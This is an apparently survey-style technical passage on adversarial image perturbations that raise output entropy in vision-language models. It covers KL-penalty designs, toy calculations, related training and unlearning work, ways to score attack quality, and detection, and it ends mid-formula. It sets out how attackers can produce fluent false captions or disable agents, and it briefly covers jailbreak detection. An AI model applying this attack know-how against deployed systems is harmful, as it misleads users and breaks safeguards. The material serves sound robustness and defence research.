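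The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems, after training with groups of eight answers. Each figure is an average over three runs.

| Positions used to raise entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 52.47% |
| All | 53.86% |
| All except the most uncertain, in correct answers only | 54.85% |
| Middle of the entropy ranking | 55.02% |

Most of the gain from selection came from protecting the most uncertain positions in successful answers. The differences are about one percentage point and the standard deviations range from 0.1 to 1.0, so three runs give modest support for the exact ranking. Random noise at its best strength reached 53.41%, close to the result for entropy at all positions.

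Wang and colleagues found that higher temperatures at the forks helped reasoning, whereas Yu and colleagues had better results when they left the forks alone. The results may differ because a higher temperature makes the model's alternatives more likely but preserves their order, while an altered image can put a worse alternative first.

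## Holding the other positions steady with a KL penalty

An altered image affects every position in a caption, so if an attacker raises entropy at only a few positions, the others drift as well. A KL penalty can limit this drift. The attacker divides the positions into a set A to attack and a set B to hold, then maximises

J = (1/|A|) Σ H(pₜ) − λ · (1/|B|) Σ KL(p₀ₜ||pₜ)

The first sum runs over A and the second over B. At position t, p₀ₜ is the model's distribution for the original image and pₜ is its distribution for the altered one. With weight λ, the attacker accepts one more nat of mean divergence at the held positions only if it raises mean entropy at the attacked ones by at least λ nats.

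The Entropy-Guided Attack and MIE use only the entropy term. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) has the opposite aim to a KL penalty. It adds the divergence to cross-entropy, instead of subtracting it, to disrupt the whole output distribution. According to *SORA* (2026), the defence TRADES maximises the divergence when simulating an attacker and minimises it in training.

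### Five positions and one image

Suppose a model captions a photograph "A cat sits on grass". The attacker targets "cat" and "grass" and tries to hold "A", "sits" and "on" steady. For simplicity, each position has two options, and the attacker can only choose the strength s, from 0 to 1, of one fixed change to the image. The five words originally lead their alternatives by 5, 1, 1.5, 4 and 1 logits. The change lowers the lead of "sits" by 2s and every other lead by s.

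The table gives the probability of each original word at the strength that maximises J.

| λ | Strength | A (held) | cat (attacked) | sits (held) | on (held) | grass (attacked) | Mean entropy, attacked | Mean KL, held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.582 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.142 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.659 | 0.027 |
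| 100 | 0.009 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.584 | under 0.001 |

With λ = 0, both attacked positions reach a tie, and the only clear flip is at "sits", which the attacker wanted to keep. With λ = 1, the attack achieves 69% of the possible increase in entropy with only 19% of the divergence. No word changes under greedy decoding, but under sampling the chance of getting both "cat" and "grass" falls from 53% to 40%. With λ = 100, the attack does almost nothing.

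A moderate penalty works well here because entropy and divergence grow at different rates. For a small change of strength s, the entropy rises by about 0.197s, while the mean divergence is about 0.103s². The first small movement therefore adds almost no divergence, and each further one adds more. Setting the derivative of 0.197s − 0.103λs² to zero gives a best strength of about 0.95/λ when λ is large, so the penalty shrinks the attack but never removes it completely.

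The same quadratic growth is a problem for PGD. At the original image, the gradient of the divergence is zero, so the first step is the same for every λ. With a step size of 0.1 and a λ of 100 in this example, PGD would go from 0 to 0.1, far past the best strength of 0.009. The penalty would then reverse the gradient and send the image back to 0, so a search with fixed steps would alternate between the two points.

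### Competition for the same pixels

The two terms compete because they depend on the same pixels. A pixel change that makes the animal harder to recognise may also make its posture harder to recognise. In the example, the only available change affects "sits" twice as much as "cat", so the attacker cannot raise the entropy at "cat" without also increasing the KL penalty at "sits".

A real image can be changed in many ways, so a penalty can redirect an attack as well as weaken it. Suppose a second change to the image could lower the leads of "cat" and "grass" by 0.5 without affecting the held words. The attacker would make this change in full at any λ. Even with λ = 100, the mean entropy would reach about 0.66 with the held positions almost unchanged. The effect of a large λ therefore depends on whether the budget allows such changes, which the objective alone does not determine.

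Held positions with a clear favourite usually keep it, because they start far from a tie. For two options, the distance to a tie is log 2 − H(p₀), which is 0.653 nats for "A", 0.603 for "on" and 0.218 for "sits". With λ = 1, the divergences at the three held positions add up to 0.081 nats, so none of the three words can have lost its lead. With λ = 0, they add up to 0.425 nats, which is enough for "sits" to lose its lead, but not "A" or "on".

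This guarantee weakens in longer texts because the penalty uses an average. In a caption with 48 held positions and a mean divergence of 0.02 nats, the total is 0.96 nats. Even if the model was certain of a word, a divergence of only log 2 = 0.693 nats at that position is enough for another word to tie with it. One held word could therefore flip while the other 47 positions barely change, and the average would still be only 0.02 nats.

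A flip at a single position can also matter more than its share of the text suggests. Researchers have reported that entropy objectives can change a model's decisions, including whether it refuses a request.

### Two directions of KL divergence

The penalty above uses KL(p₀||p), which weights each option by its original probability, so it is large when the model gives low probability to options that were originally likely. The reverse, KL(p||p₀), weights each option by its new probability, so it is large when the model gives high probability to options that were originally very unlikely.

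Suppose a held position originally has probabilities of 0.5 for "sits", 0.499 for "lies" and 0.001 for "flies". The table compares two ways these probabilities could change.

| New probabilities for sits, lies, flies | What changes | KL(p₀||p) | KL(p||p₀) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.989, 0.01, 0.001 | "lies" almost disappears | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | "flies" becomes plausible | 0.22 | 0.88 |

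The two directions of the KL divergence rank the changes differently. In the first row, every likely caption still makes sense, but KL(p₀||p) is high because the model has lost a good alternative. In the second row, one in five sampled captions describes a flying cat, but KL(p₀||p) is only 0.22.

More generally, suppose a share m of the probability moves to options that originally had almost none, and the other probabilities shrink in proportion. KL(p₀||p) is then about −log(1 − m), no matter how improbable those options were. But KL(p||p₀) grows without limit as their original probability approaches zero.

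This difference matters for entropy attacks because raising entropy moves probability towards unlikely tokens. If this also happens to some extent at the held positions, the change there will tend to look like the second row. An attacker who wants fluent text therefore has reason to prefer KL(p||p₀), although this direction does little to preserve the variety of the original text.

### When the reference is out of date

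The penalty's main weakness is that its reference distributions come from the original caption. Once the model writes a different word, these distributions describe the continuation of a caption the model is no longer writing.

Suppose the attack succeeds and the model writes "A dog" instead of "A cat". The reference for the next position is still the distribution after "A cat", say 0.82 for "sits", 0.17 for "sleeps" and 0.01 for "runs". With teacher forcing, the attacker also computes the new distribution after "A cat", so the penalty only constrains how the model would continue that text. It can be close to zero even if the model goes on to describe a race after writing "A dog".

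Measuring the new distribution after "A dog" does not solve the problem if the reference stays the same. If the model now gives "sits" and "sleeps" a probability of 0.1 each and "runs" 0.8, KL(p₀||p) is 1.77 nats, which is a large penalty for a sensible continuation. A change in length also causes a mismatch. If the model writes "A small dog", every later word moves by one position, and the attacker compares the distribution for a noun with a reference for a verb.

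The attacker could instead calculate a new reference by giving the model the original image and the new text. Both distributions would then be conditioned on "A dog", and the divergence would measure only the effect of the altered pixels. But the reference would be the model's continuation of a false statement about a photograph of a cat, and that continuation may be odd. The penalty would also not apply to later changes caused by the new text alone.

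The penalty is most reliable when no word flips or when the flipped word is near the end, because a successful attack on an early word makes most of the reference distributions obsolete.

### Selective penalties in reinforcement learning

Researchers have tested similar combinations of entropy and KL terms in training, which changes a model's parameters instead of its input. Training can adjust millions or billions of parameters over many examples, whereas an image attack has to produce all its effects through a small change to one image. The training results can show how the two terms interact, but not whether an image perturbation could achieve the same balance.

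*Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Archer, a reinforcement learning method for mathematics and programming. Archer ranks the tokens in each response by entropy but does not maximise entropy directly. The top 20% get no KL penalty and are allowed larger updates, while the rest get a penalty with a weight of 0.001. This gives the uncertain tokens more freedom to change and keeps the confident ones closer to the original model, on the theory that confident tokens mostly carry factual knowledge.

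They varied the penalty on the confident tokens and measured the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems:

| KL weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26.6% |
| 0.001 | 29.4% |
| 0.005 | 26.2% |

Without the penalty, entropy fell quickly and the model's responses became repetitive. The larger weight kept the model close to its starting point but slowed learning. As in the toy example, an intermediate weight works best, although here the penalty competes with a reward for correct answers instead of an entropy term.

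In a separate test on Qwen3-4B, leaving the confident tokens out of training gave slightly lower average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks (66.0%) than training them under the penalty (67.1%). Liu, Wang and colleagues explain that updates to different tokens in a sequence affect one another. The same is true of positions in an image attack, so leaving a position out of the objective does not hold it steady.

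Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, also apply the KL penalty only to low-entropy tokens. Most of these tokens get a weight of 0.5, and those that contribute most to the loss of entropy get a weight of 2. Their method, SENT, also orders the training questions from easy to hard. Averaging their ablation results over six mathematics benchmarks gives these accuracies for a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

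| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 35.4% |
| Ordered questions only | 42.1% |
| Selective KL penalty only | 43.3% |
| Both | 43.8% |

The selective penalty works well without the ordered questions, but ordering the questions produces most of the same gain, so each can partly replace the other. Cao and colleagues also tried adding entropy directly to the objective. This raised average accuracy on the same measure to 40.4%, above ordinary GRPO, but entropy kept growing and made training unstable.

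The KL weights in SENT are 500 to 2,000 times the one in Archer, although both methods penalise low-entropy tokens and both tests used the same base model. A value of λ chosen for one objective and training setup therefore means little in another.

In reinforcement learning, the reference is also less likely to go out of date, because it is a second model that is given the same response as the model in training. Both distributions are therefore always conditioned on the same preceding words.

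The trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance also appears in speech translation. *Cross-Modal Robustness Transfer (CMRT)* (2026) trains a model to give similar outputs for ordinary and adversarial inputs, and varies the weight of its KL term from 1 to 10. Higher weights improved translation of the adversarial inputs but reduced performance on the original test set, and the improvement levelled off after a weight of 8.

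### Entropy and KL on the same tokens

An objective can also raise entropy and penalise divergence at the same positions. If the model's distribution at a position could take any form, maximising H(p) − λ KL(p||p₀) would have an exact solution:

p ∝ p₀^(λ/(1+λ))

Yu and colleagues use an equivalent formula in terms of the logits to relate their image perturbations to reinforcement learning that rewards entropy. The formula has the same effect as raising the sampling temperature to 1 + 1/λ. With λ = 1, the cat photograph's probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) become about (0.52, 0.28, 0.20). The distribution becomes flatter, but the order of the options never changes. Combining the two terms at one position therefore adds variety but cannot by itself produce a flip.

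Yu and colleagues alter the image without a KL penalty and apply one later, when they update the model. Their derivation also shows that image steps of the same size are equivalent to different amounts of entropy regularisation for different images, because some outputs respond more strongly to pixel changes. In an attack, a fixed λ could likewise be too strict for one image and too loose for another.

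*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses both terms in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The method, EKSFT, selects the tokens where the model is most uncertain or has moved furthest from the original model. At those tokens, it stops imitating the examples and instead rewards entropy and penalises KL(p||p₀). The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition mathematics questions, calculated from the paper's ablation results.

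| Terms applied to the selected tokens | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 39.4% | 41.3% |
| KL penalty only | 39.6% | 40.8% |
| Entropy reward only | 38.6% | 40.2% |
| Both | 41.6% | 43.1% |

Rewarding entropy without the KL penalty gave the lowest average for both models, while using both terms gave the highest. The entropy reward seems to help only when something limits how much the model can change. The differences are about one to three percentage points on small sets of questions, so the exact size of this interaction is less certain than its existence.

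EKSFT is a weaker guide to the attack objective than Archer or SENT in one respect, because it applies the KL penalty to the most uncertain tokens, while an attacker would use the penalty to hold the other positions steady.

### Localised entropy in unlearning

The closest match to the attack objective comes from machine unlearning, which tries to remove chosen knowledge from a model without retraining it from scratch. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduces PALU, a method that divides the tokens in each answer into three groups. It flattens the distributions for the first few tokens of each sensitive phrase, applies a KL penalty to the common tokens outside those phrases, and leaves the remaining sensitive tokens out of the objective. The penalty is KL(p₀||p), where p₀ is the original model's distribution.

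At each attacked position, PALU takes the original model's 5,000 highest-ranked tokens and pulls their logits towards one common value, without computing entropy directly. This reduces the variance of those logits, which makes the distribution over the tokens more even. Using the average logit of the whole vocabulary as the common value also lowers the total probability of these tokens.

The main tests used TOFU, a set of questions on 200 invented authors. Zhai and colleagues trained models on the set and then tried to remove 5% of it from the models. Sensitive tokens made up about 27.5% of the answers to be removed. The next table shows the results for Llama-2-7B when the method changes different sensitive tokens.

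| Tokens to flatten | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| Three at random | 0.11 | 0.603 |
| All | 0.63 | 0.609 |
| First three | 0.71 | 0.624 |

Utility combines several measures of performance on information the model should keep. It was 0.628 before unlearning and 0.627 for a model never trained on the data to be forgotten, so changing only the first three tokens did little damage to utility.

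Zhai and colleagues conclude that disrupting the start of a phrase is enough to disrupt the rest. The results support this, but the forget-quality scores are p-values from a statistical test that compares the model with one trained without the forgotten data. A high value means that the test found no clear difference, so 0.71 does not show more forgetting than 0.63. Even at 0.11, the difference would not be significant at the conventional 5% level. The order also reversed on the larger Llama-2-13B, with 0.50 for the first three tokens and 0.58 for all of them.

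The number of alternatives also matters. When PALU changed the logit of only the most likely token, the model's utility fell almost to zero. Performance recovered as the number of tokens grew, and levelled off at about 5,000 tokens.

If disrupting the start of a phrase changes everything after it, the common tokens later in the answer follow different words from those in the training text. PALU still compares its predictions for these tokens with the original model's along the original answer, so its references can become outdated, as an attacker's can. Its answers stayed fairly fluent, scoring 0.81, compared with 0.86 before unlearning, which suggests that an outdated reference can still help preserve ordinary language even when it no longer matches the answer.

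Zhai and colleagues searched over KL weights of 1, 2, 5 and 10 but did not publish a comparison of them or a test without the penalty, so it is unknown how much the KL term contributes to PALU's fluency and utility. They tested the method only on text models and left models that also process images to future work.

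## Measuring what an attack does to output quality

An attacker who wants people to believe a false caption needs the caption to be fluent and usually needs its other details to match the picture. A caption that calls a stop sign a speed limit sign may go unnoticed, but not if it also describes animals that aren't in the picture. An attacker who only wants to disable a system needs neither. For example, a website owner trying to keep out AI agents succeeds whether the attack makes them output gibberish, a refusal or a false description.

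Some attacks that waste computing degrade the visible output, while others preserve it. The captions from verbose images are long and mostly wrong, which a user would notice. *Hidden Tail* (2025) describes images that make a model add a long run of special tokens that the user doesn't see. In tests with six such tokens on Qwen2.5-VL, outputs averaged 1,715 tokens, of which only 165 were visible, and the paper reports that the visible answer kept its quality. An attacker using this method needs good visible output even more than one who wants to spread a falsehood.

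### Five measures on one caption

CIDEr is the usual score for image captions. It compares a caption with human-written reference captions of the same image by counting the sequences of one to four words that they share. Sequences that are rare across the dataset get more weight. For each sequence length, CIDEr takes the cosine between the two sets of weighted counts, then averages the results over the four lengths and the references. He et al. report the drop in CIDEr, which is the clean caption's score minus the attacked caption's score.

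Perplexity measures fluency and needs no reference:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) )

Here P comes from a language model and T is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. This model should be different from the one under attack. When a model samples a token, the expected value of −log P under that same model is the entropy at that position, so perplexity computed with the attacked model would mostly measure the attack's objective again. Perplexity is also a poor check for repetitive text, which can score well because it is easy to predict.

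Embedding similarity is the cosine between a sentence encoder's vectors for the two captions. Task accuracy is the share of questions about the image that the model answers correctly.

The last measure is success as rated by a language model, which depends on the rater's scoring rule. *V-Attack* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to make models mistake one object for another, such as a cat for a dog. Its rater gives a response 0 if it contains the original word but not the target word or a close relative of it, 1 if it contains the target but not the original, and 0.5 otherwise.

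Suppose the correct caption is "A cat sits on the grass", and the attacker's target is "dog". The table gives scores for four other captions. The CIDEr column uses a simplified version of the metric, with one reference and equal weights for all sequences, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Caption | CIDEr, simplified | Perplexity | Embedding similarity | Names the right animal | Rated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
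| A cat sits on the grass | 1.00 | low | 1 | yes | 0 |
| A kitten rests on the lawn | 0.18 | low | high | yes, if "kitten" counts | 0.5 |
| A dog sits on the grass | 0.57 | low | fairly high | no | 1 |
| Two men repair red buses | 0 | low | low | no | 0.5 |
| Qx of of 7 ly bus | 0 | high | low | no | 0.5 |

The false caption about a dog shares five of its six words with the reference, three of its five word pairs, two of its four triples and one of its three four-word sequences. These fractions average 0.57. The correct paraphrase shares only "a", "on", "the" and the pair "on the". CIDEr's real weights would lower the paraphrase's score further, because nearly every caption contains those words. Using several references helps, because another writer may have chosen "kitten".

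The last two captions get the same CIDEr score because neither shares a word with the reference. A large drop in CIDEr therefore shows that an attack changed the wording a lot, but not whether the model now writes convincing falsehoods or nonsense. In this example, only perplexity distinguishes the last two captions, but it can't distinguish true captions from false ones. An attacker who wants a believable falsehood therefore has to measure both fluency and truth.

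*VLATTACK* (2023) reports captions unrelated to the image, some with broken characters and incomplete sentences. *Robust CLIP* (2024) attacks each image against five reference captions in turn, and stops once the CIDEr score falls below 10 on MS-COCO or below 2 on Flickr30k, another captioning dataset. These thresholds are less than a tenth of the original model's scores. Stopping early saves computation when the aim is to measure robustness, but a caption can score below the threshold because it is false, broken or just unusually worded.

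He et al. also sort captions into three groups: correct and safe, wrong but safe, and harmful. There is no group for incoherent text, so a harmless caption that degenerates into stray letters would presumably count as wrong but safe, the same as a fluent caption with a harmless mistake.

### Fluency and meaning in attacks on text

Researchers who attack text classifiers faced a similar problem earlier, but with the input rather than the output. If an attacker replaces words in a positive film review and makes it negative, a classifier that labels it negative has made no mistake. The altered text has to keep its original meaning, and it should also read as ordinary language.

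*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two attacks that replace words with synonyms, one of them TextFooler. The altered texts often had a different meaning, and 38% of the changes introduced grammatical errors. Morris and colleagues then asked people how similar the words and sentences had to be to preserve the meaning, and tightened the attacks' limits to match. The success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points, so most of the apparent successes had relied on changes that people would not accept.

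Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, put both requirements into the objective instead. Their attack minimises a sum of three terms:

- a margin loss that is low when the classifier is wrong
- λ₁ times the negative log-probability of the altered text under a language model
- λ₂ times a measure of how far its meaning has moved from the original

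The second term is the length of the text multiplied by the logarithm of its perplexity. Unlike the limits that Morris and colleagues imposed, these terms are penalties, so the attack can still produce an awkward sentence if that sentence fools the classifier well enough.

Pixel attacks on VLMs don't affect the input's grammar, so the relevant measure is how much of the output stays correct and readable when the attacker wants to change only one part. Since 2025, several attacks that don't use entropy have tried to change one part of the output while preserving the rest. They are a useful comparison for an entropy attack with a KL penalty.

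### Hiding a region of the image

*VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) uses an attack to protect privacy. The user marks a region of a photograph, and the attack changes the image so that a vision-language model no longer reports what is in that region but still describes the rest. Within the image encoder, the attack minimises attention from all patches to the marked ones. It also shrinks the marked patches' value vectors, which hold the content those patches pass on.

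The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the models could detect a labelled object before the attack. The region to hide was the box around that object. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues then asked each model whether the object was in the attacked image, and used embedding similarity to compare the new caption with the original. The table also includes PRM, an attack that disrupts the encoder's patch vectors. They restricted PRM to the same region, and neither attack had a perturbation budget in this test.

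| Model | VIP: object detected | VIP: caption similarity | PRM: object detected | PRM: caption similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 1.7% | 0.51 | 13.5% | 0.34 |
| InstructBLIP | 10.5% | 0.30 | 17.5% | 0.10 |
| BLIP-2 | 6.1% | 0.30 | 14.3% | 0.06 |

VIP hid more objects than PRM and kept the captions closer to the originals. The paper describes the meaning of the remaining image as intact, but a similarity of 0.30 is weak support for that. Even a perfect result would score below 1, though, because the boxes covered about 62% of the image on average and a caption that leaves out the hidden object has to change a great deal. Captions of the same photographs with the region cut out would give a fairer reference.

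The two columns for each attack also cover different sets of images, because Brachemi Meftah and colleagues calculated similarity only for images where the model failed to detect the object. The detection question has no control, and a model that answered "no" to everything would score 0%.

High similarity doesn't always mean a caption is accurate, either. When the attack on LLaVA only shrank the value vectors, caption similarity rose to 0.73, but the model still detected only 58% of the objects. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues looked at some of the captions and found that the model had often replaced the object with a related one, such as a sea anemone for a lionfish, which they think explains the high score. As with the dog caption above, an encoder places related things close together whether or not the caption is true.

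Changing the number of attacked encoder layers produced the clearest trade-off. On BLIP-2, attacking 24 layers gave the results in the table. Attacking 32 raised similarity to 0.45, but the model detected 65% of the objects. Changing the perturbation limit had a less regular effect. With a limit of 20/255, BLIP-2 detected 31% of the objects and similarity was 0.27. With a limit of 51/255, it detected 12% and similarity was only 0.18, which was worse on both measures than having no limit.

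VIP's objective has no term that protects the rest of the image. VIP's selectivity comes entirely from the choice of patches, just as the selectivity of the Entropy-Guided Attack comes from the choice of positions.

### Changing the answer to one question

*Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) does include such a term. Its attack, IPGA, is designed to make a model answer one question about an image falsely, such as the colour of someone's coat, while its other answers stay correct. A component called a Q-Former summarises the image in 32 vectors for a language model, and IPGA moves these vectors towards the text of the false answer.

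A second version, IPGA-R, finds the three vectors most similar to the false answer and holds the other 29 steady. Its penalty is

λ Σ ‖qᵢ − qᵢ⁰‖²

where qᵢ is a vector for the altered image, qᵢ⁰ is the same vector for the original image, and the sum covers the 29 held vectors. The penalty resembles the KL penalty on held positions, but it has one advantage. The reference vectors depend only on the original image, so they don't go out of date when the model writes a different word. The disadvantage is that holding internal vectors steady guarantees less about the final text.

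Cao and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,065 images with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Each image had one question to attack and one unrelated question about another part of the image. They kept only cases where every model had answered both questions correctly, so accuracy on the unrelated questions was 100% before the attack. The first figure in each table cell is the share of attacked questions that got the chosen false answer, and the second is the accuracy on the unrelated questions. Chain-of-Attack is an earlier method that works on the representation of the whole image.

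| Model | Chain-of-Attack | IPGA | IPGA-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 82%, 61% | 83%, 81% | 83%, 85% |
| InstructBLIP | 77%, 70% | 83%, 80% | 86%, 86% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 65%, 66% | 67%, 71% | 67%, 74% |
| LLaVA | 61%, 65% | 66%, 75% | 65%, 77% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 52%, 74% | 54%, 82% | 52%, 83% |

The penalty raised accuracy on unrelated questions by 1.2 to 5.5 percentage points. It lowered attack success by at most 1.5 points, and on three of the models success rose slightly. This trade-off is much better than the one Morris and colleagues found for text, but a mild penalty also constrains an attack less than a strict limit does. IPGA achieved most of its improvement over Chain-of-Attack without the penalty. On BLIP-2, for example, accuracy was 20 points higher under IPGA than under Chain-of-Attack, and the penalty added another five. The penalty therefore seems to matter less than where the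 attack acts on the model.

An attacker needs both results on the same image, and these separate averages only set limits on how often that happened. On BLIP-2, IPGA-R produced the false answer on 83.3% of images and preserved the unrelated answer on 85.2%, so it did both on between 68.5% and 83.3% of images. For Chain-of-Attack, the range is 42.6% to 60.9%. The ranges don't overlap, so IPGA-R is also the better attack on this model by the joint measure.

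A caption is harder to keep intact than a single answer because it makes several statements. If each caption stated five facts, and each fact had an independent 85% chance of surviving the attack, all five would survive in only about 44% of captions.

Accuracy on unrelated questions can also be high because an attack hardly works. On 500 images, IPGA-R made GPT-4 give the false answer in 16.6% of cases and left 93.2% of the unrelated answers correct. For Gemini 2.5, the figures were 8.2% and 92.6%. These models answered a larger share of the unrelated questions correctly than the open models did, mainly because the images had less effect on them.

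### Replacing one object

Nie and colleagues' attack aims to replace one object in a model's description without changing the rest of the scene. It uses the value vectors in the last attention layer of an image encoder, the same kind of vector that VIP shrinks. They argue that each of these vectors describes its own part of the image more precisely than the encoder's final patch vectors, which mix in information from the whole scene. The attack selects the value vectors that best match a word such as "cat", then moves them away from "cat" and towards "dog".

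The attack averaged 0.567 for captions and 0.560 for questions about the object across 300 photographs and four models, using a budget of 16/255 and several encoders as substitutes for the target models. The best earlier method, M-Attack, scored 0.450 and 0.411. In a separate test on ImageNet, halving the budget to 8/255 lowered three models' caption scores by 0.11 to 0.13, with the highest score falling from 0.47 to 0.35.

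The paper calls these scores success rates, but they are averages of ratings of 0, 0.5 or 1. An average of 0.567 could mean that the attack replaced the object in 57% of captions and failed in the rest, or that it fully succeeded in only 13% and scored 0.5 in the rest. Claude 4's caption score of 0.263 is possible without any full replacements.

The scoring rule in *V-Attack* matters for any comparison with entropy attacks. An attack that turned every caption into gibberish would score 0.5, because neither keyword would appear. That is higher than M-Attack's result, even though the attacker would have had no control over what the model wrote. Reporting how often each score (0, 0.5 or 1) occurs would solve most of this problem.

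Nie and colleagues checked the ratings by having four language models apply the same rule, and the average scores differed by at most 0.033. This shows that the models applied the rule in the same way, but not that the rule matches what people would call a successful attack. He and colleagues' comparison of their judge with human labels is more informative for that reason.

The rule also depends only on the two keywords in the caption. The paper's examples suggest that the rest of the caption often stays accurate. In one, GPT-4o describes an apple next to a black office telephone on a desk. But a caption that got the other details wrong would receive the same rating. Nie and colleagues also noticed that GPT-4o sometimes gave the false answer along with a warning that the image might be AI-generated, particularly when the noise was easy to see. The rule counts these answers as successes, even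 though the warning makes a reader less likely to believe them.

### What a fair trade-off curve would plot

For an attacker who wants a believable falsehood, a fair curve would plot the share of images for which the model makes the intended false statement against the accuracy of its other statements. Each point would be one setting of the attack, such as a value of λ. Fluency should be measured separately, by a language model that is not under attack, because an average of accuracy and fluency would not show which one had dropped.

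An evaluation should report both axes for every test image, including those where the attack failed, along with the share of images that meet both conditions. Testing the model on unaltered images and on images with random noise of the same size as the attack's perturbation would show how many errors it makes without the attack. Comparing entropy with cross-entropy or a margin objective would require the same budget, number of steps, attacked positions and decoding method for each.

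An attacker who wants to disable a system needs a different curve. For a patch that keeps agents off a website, the curve would plot the share of tasks agents fail against how much of the page people can still read.

It is unclear whether anyone has published a curve of either kind for an entropy attack. He and colleagues plotted the drop in CIDEr against the share of positions attacked, which is a useful setting to vary, but their plot doesn't separate falsehoods from gibberish or show how much of the caption is still true. Cao and colleagues came closer, though without using entropy. They varied the number of vectors that the penalty leaves free, from one to nine, and measured both the attack's success rate and accuracy on unrelated questions. Accuracy fell as more vectors became free, while the attack succeeded most often with three.

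## Detecting and resisting entropy attacks

A model's owner can calculate the entropy of every prediction and set aside any input whose prediction has an entropy above a threshold. This should catch an attack that raises entropy more easily than a strong cross-entropy attack. The prediction for the cat photograph starts with an entropy of 0.802 nats, and an entropy attack moves it towards the maximum of 1.099. A cross-entropy attack that ends at (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) lowers the entropy to 0.394 nats, so the image passes the check even though the classifier now confidently labels it a dog.

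Detecting an attack doesn't always stop it. An attacker who wants to waste doctors' time succeeds if the hospital sends every flagged image to a doctor to check. Detection helps only if the hospital responds differently, such as by retaking the image or blocking its source.

### Detection by dropout variance

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, developed an early detector for images that attackers alter to cause misclassification. They assumed that such images lie away from the training data, and combined two measurements to find them. The first is a density estimate, which is low when the network's internal vector for an image is far from its vectors for training images of the predicted class. The second is the variance of the prediction when the network runs T = 50 times with random parts switched off:

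U(x) = (1/T) Σ ‖ŷₜ‖² − ‖(1/T) Σ ŷₜ‖²

Here ŷₜ is the list of class probabilities from run t. The variance is meant to catch altered images that lie close to the training data but near a class boundary, which the density estimate may miss. An altered image that is close to the training data and far from any class boundary is hard to detect with either measurement.

The detector scored between 85% and 93% on several standard tasks. These scores measure how well it ranked adversarial images above a comparison group, and guessing at random would score 50%. The group included both clean images and images with random noise, so the detector couldn't do well by flagging every noisy image.

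Ledda and colleagues describe a stronger result for dropout variance alone. A detector with a variance threshold of 0.02 rejected 96% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10 and only 1% of ordinary ones. Later attacks that took the detector into account defeated it by also reducing the variance, though one of them made a notably large change to the image.

Even a false alarm rate of 1% can be too high if attacks are rare. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, a detector that catches 96% of attacks would raise 96 correct alarms and 999 false ones in 100,000 images.

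Dropout variance measures how much predictions differ between runs, not their entropy. An entropy attack that makes every run produce the same high-entropy prediction would therefore pass a variance check. The detector's success against misclassification attacks doesn't establish how well it would detect entropy attacks.

### Average entropy and entropy at single positions

When a model generates text, its owner can monitor the average entropy or the entropy at each position. Suppose a 60-token caption normally has 12 uncertain positions averaging 1.5 nats of entropy and 48 confident ones averaging 0.1 nats. The overall average is 0.38 nats. An attack that doubles the entropy at the uncertain positions raises the overall average to 0.68 nats, which may be enough to notice. An attack that raises the entropy only at the first position, from 0.5 to 2.5 nats, adds just 0.03 nats to the overall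 average.

Checking each position separately would reveal the second attack, but it makes false alarms more likely. If each position in a clean caption had an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, 45% of clean captions would trigger an alarm. To limit false alarms to 1% of clean captions, the chance at each position would have to be about one in 6,000. An owner who expects an attack on the first token can avoid this problem by checking only that token.

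Clean captions can also have high entropy, because a blurred photograph may be hard to describe and a clear one may allow several good wordings. In the earlier choice between "couch" (0.45), "sofa" (0.40) and "bench" (0.15), counting the two synonyms as one option reduces the entropy from 1.01 to 0.42 nats. Grouping whole answers by meaning applies the same idea to longer texts but takes much more computation.

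An attack can also change a word without raising entropy much. Moving those three probabilities to 0.42, 0.43 and 0.15 changes the top word but adds less than 0.002 nats. If the new word is wrong, the model may still continue from it with its usual confidence. An attacker whose goal is to make the model uncertain has to raise entropy, but can stop just below the detection threshold.

### A detector based on important tokens

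In *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) tested SENTRY, a token-based detector, on language models without image input. The attacks were harmful requests altered to get past a model's safety training. Such attacks aren't designed to raise entropy, but Rubenbauer and colleagues expected them to raise it because the resulting responses are unlike the model's training data.

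SENTRY scores the first ten tokens of a response with a weighted average:

score = Σ wᵢ · (−log pᵢ)

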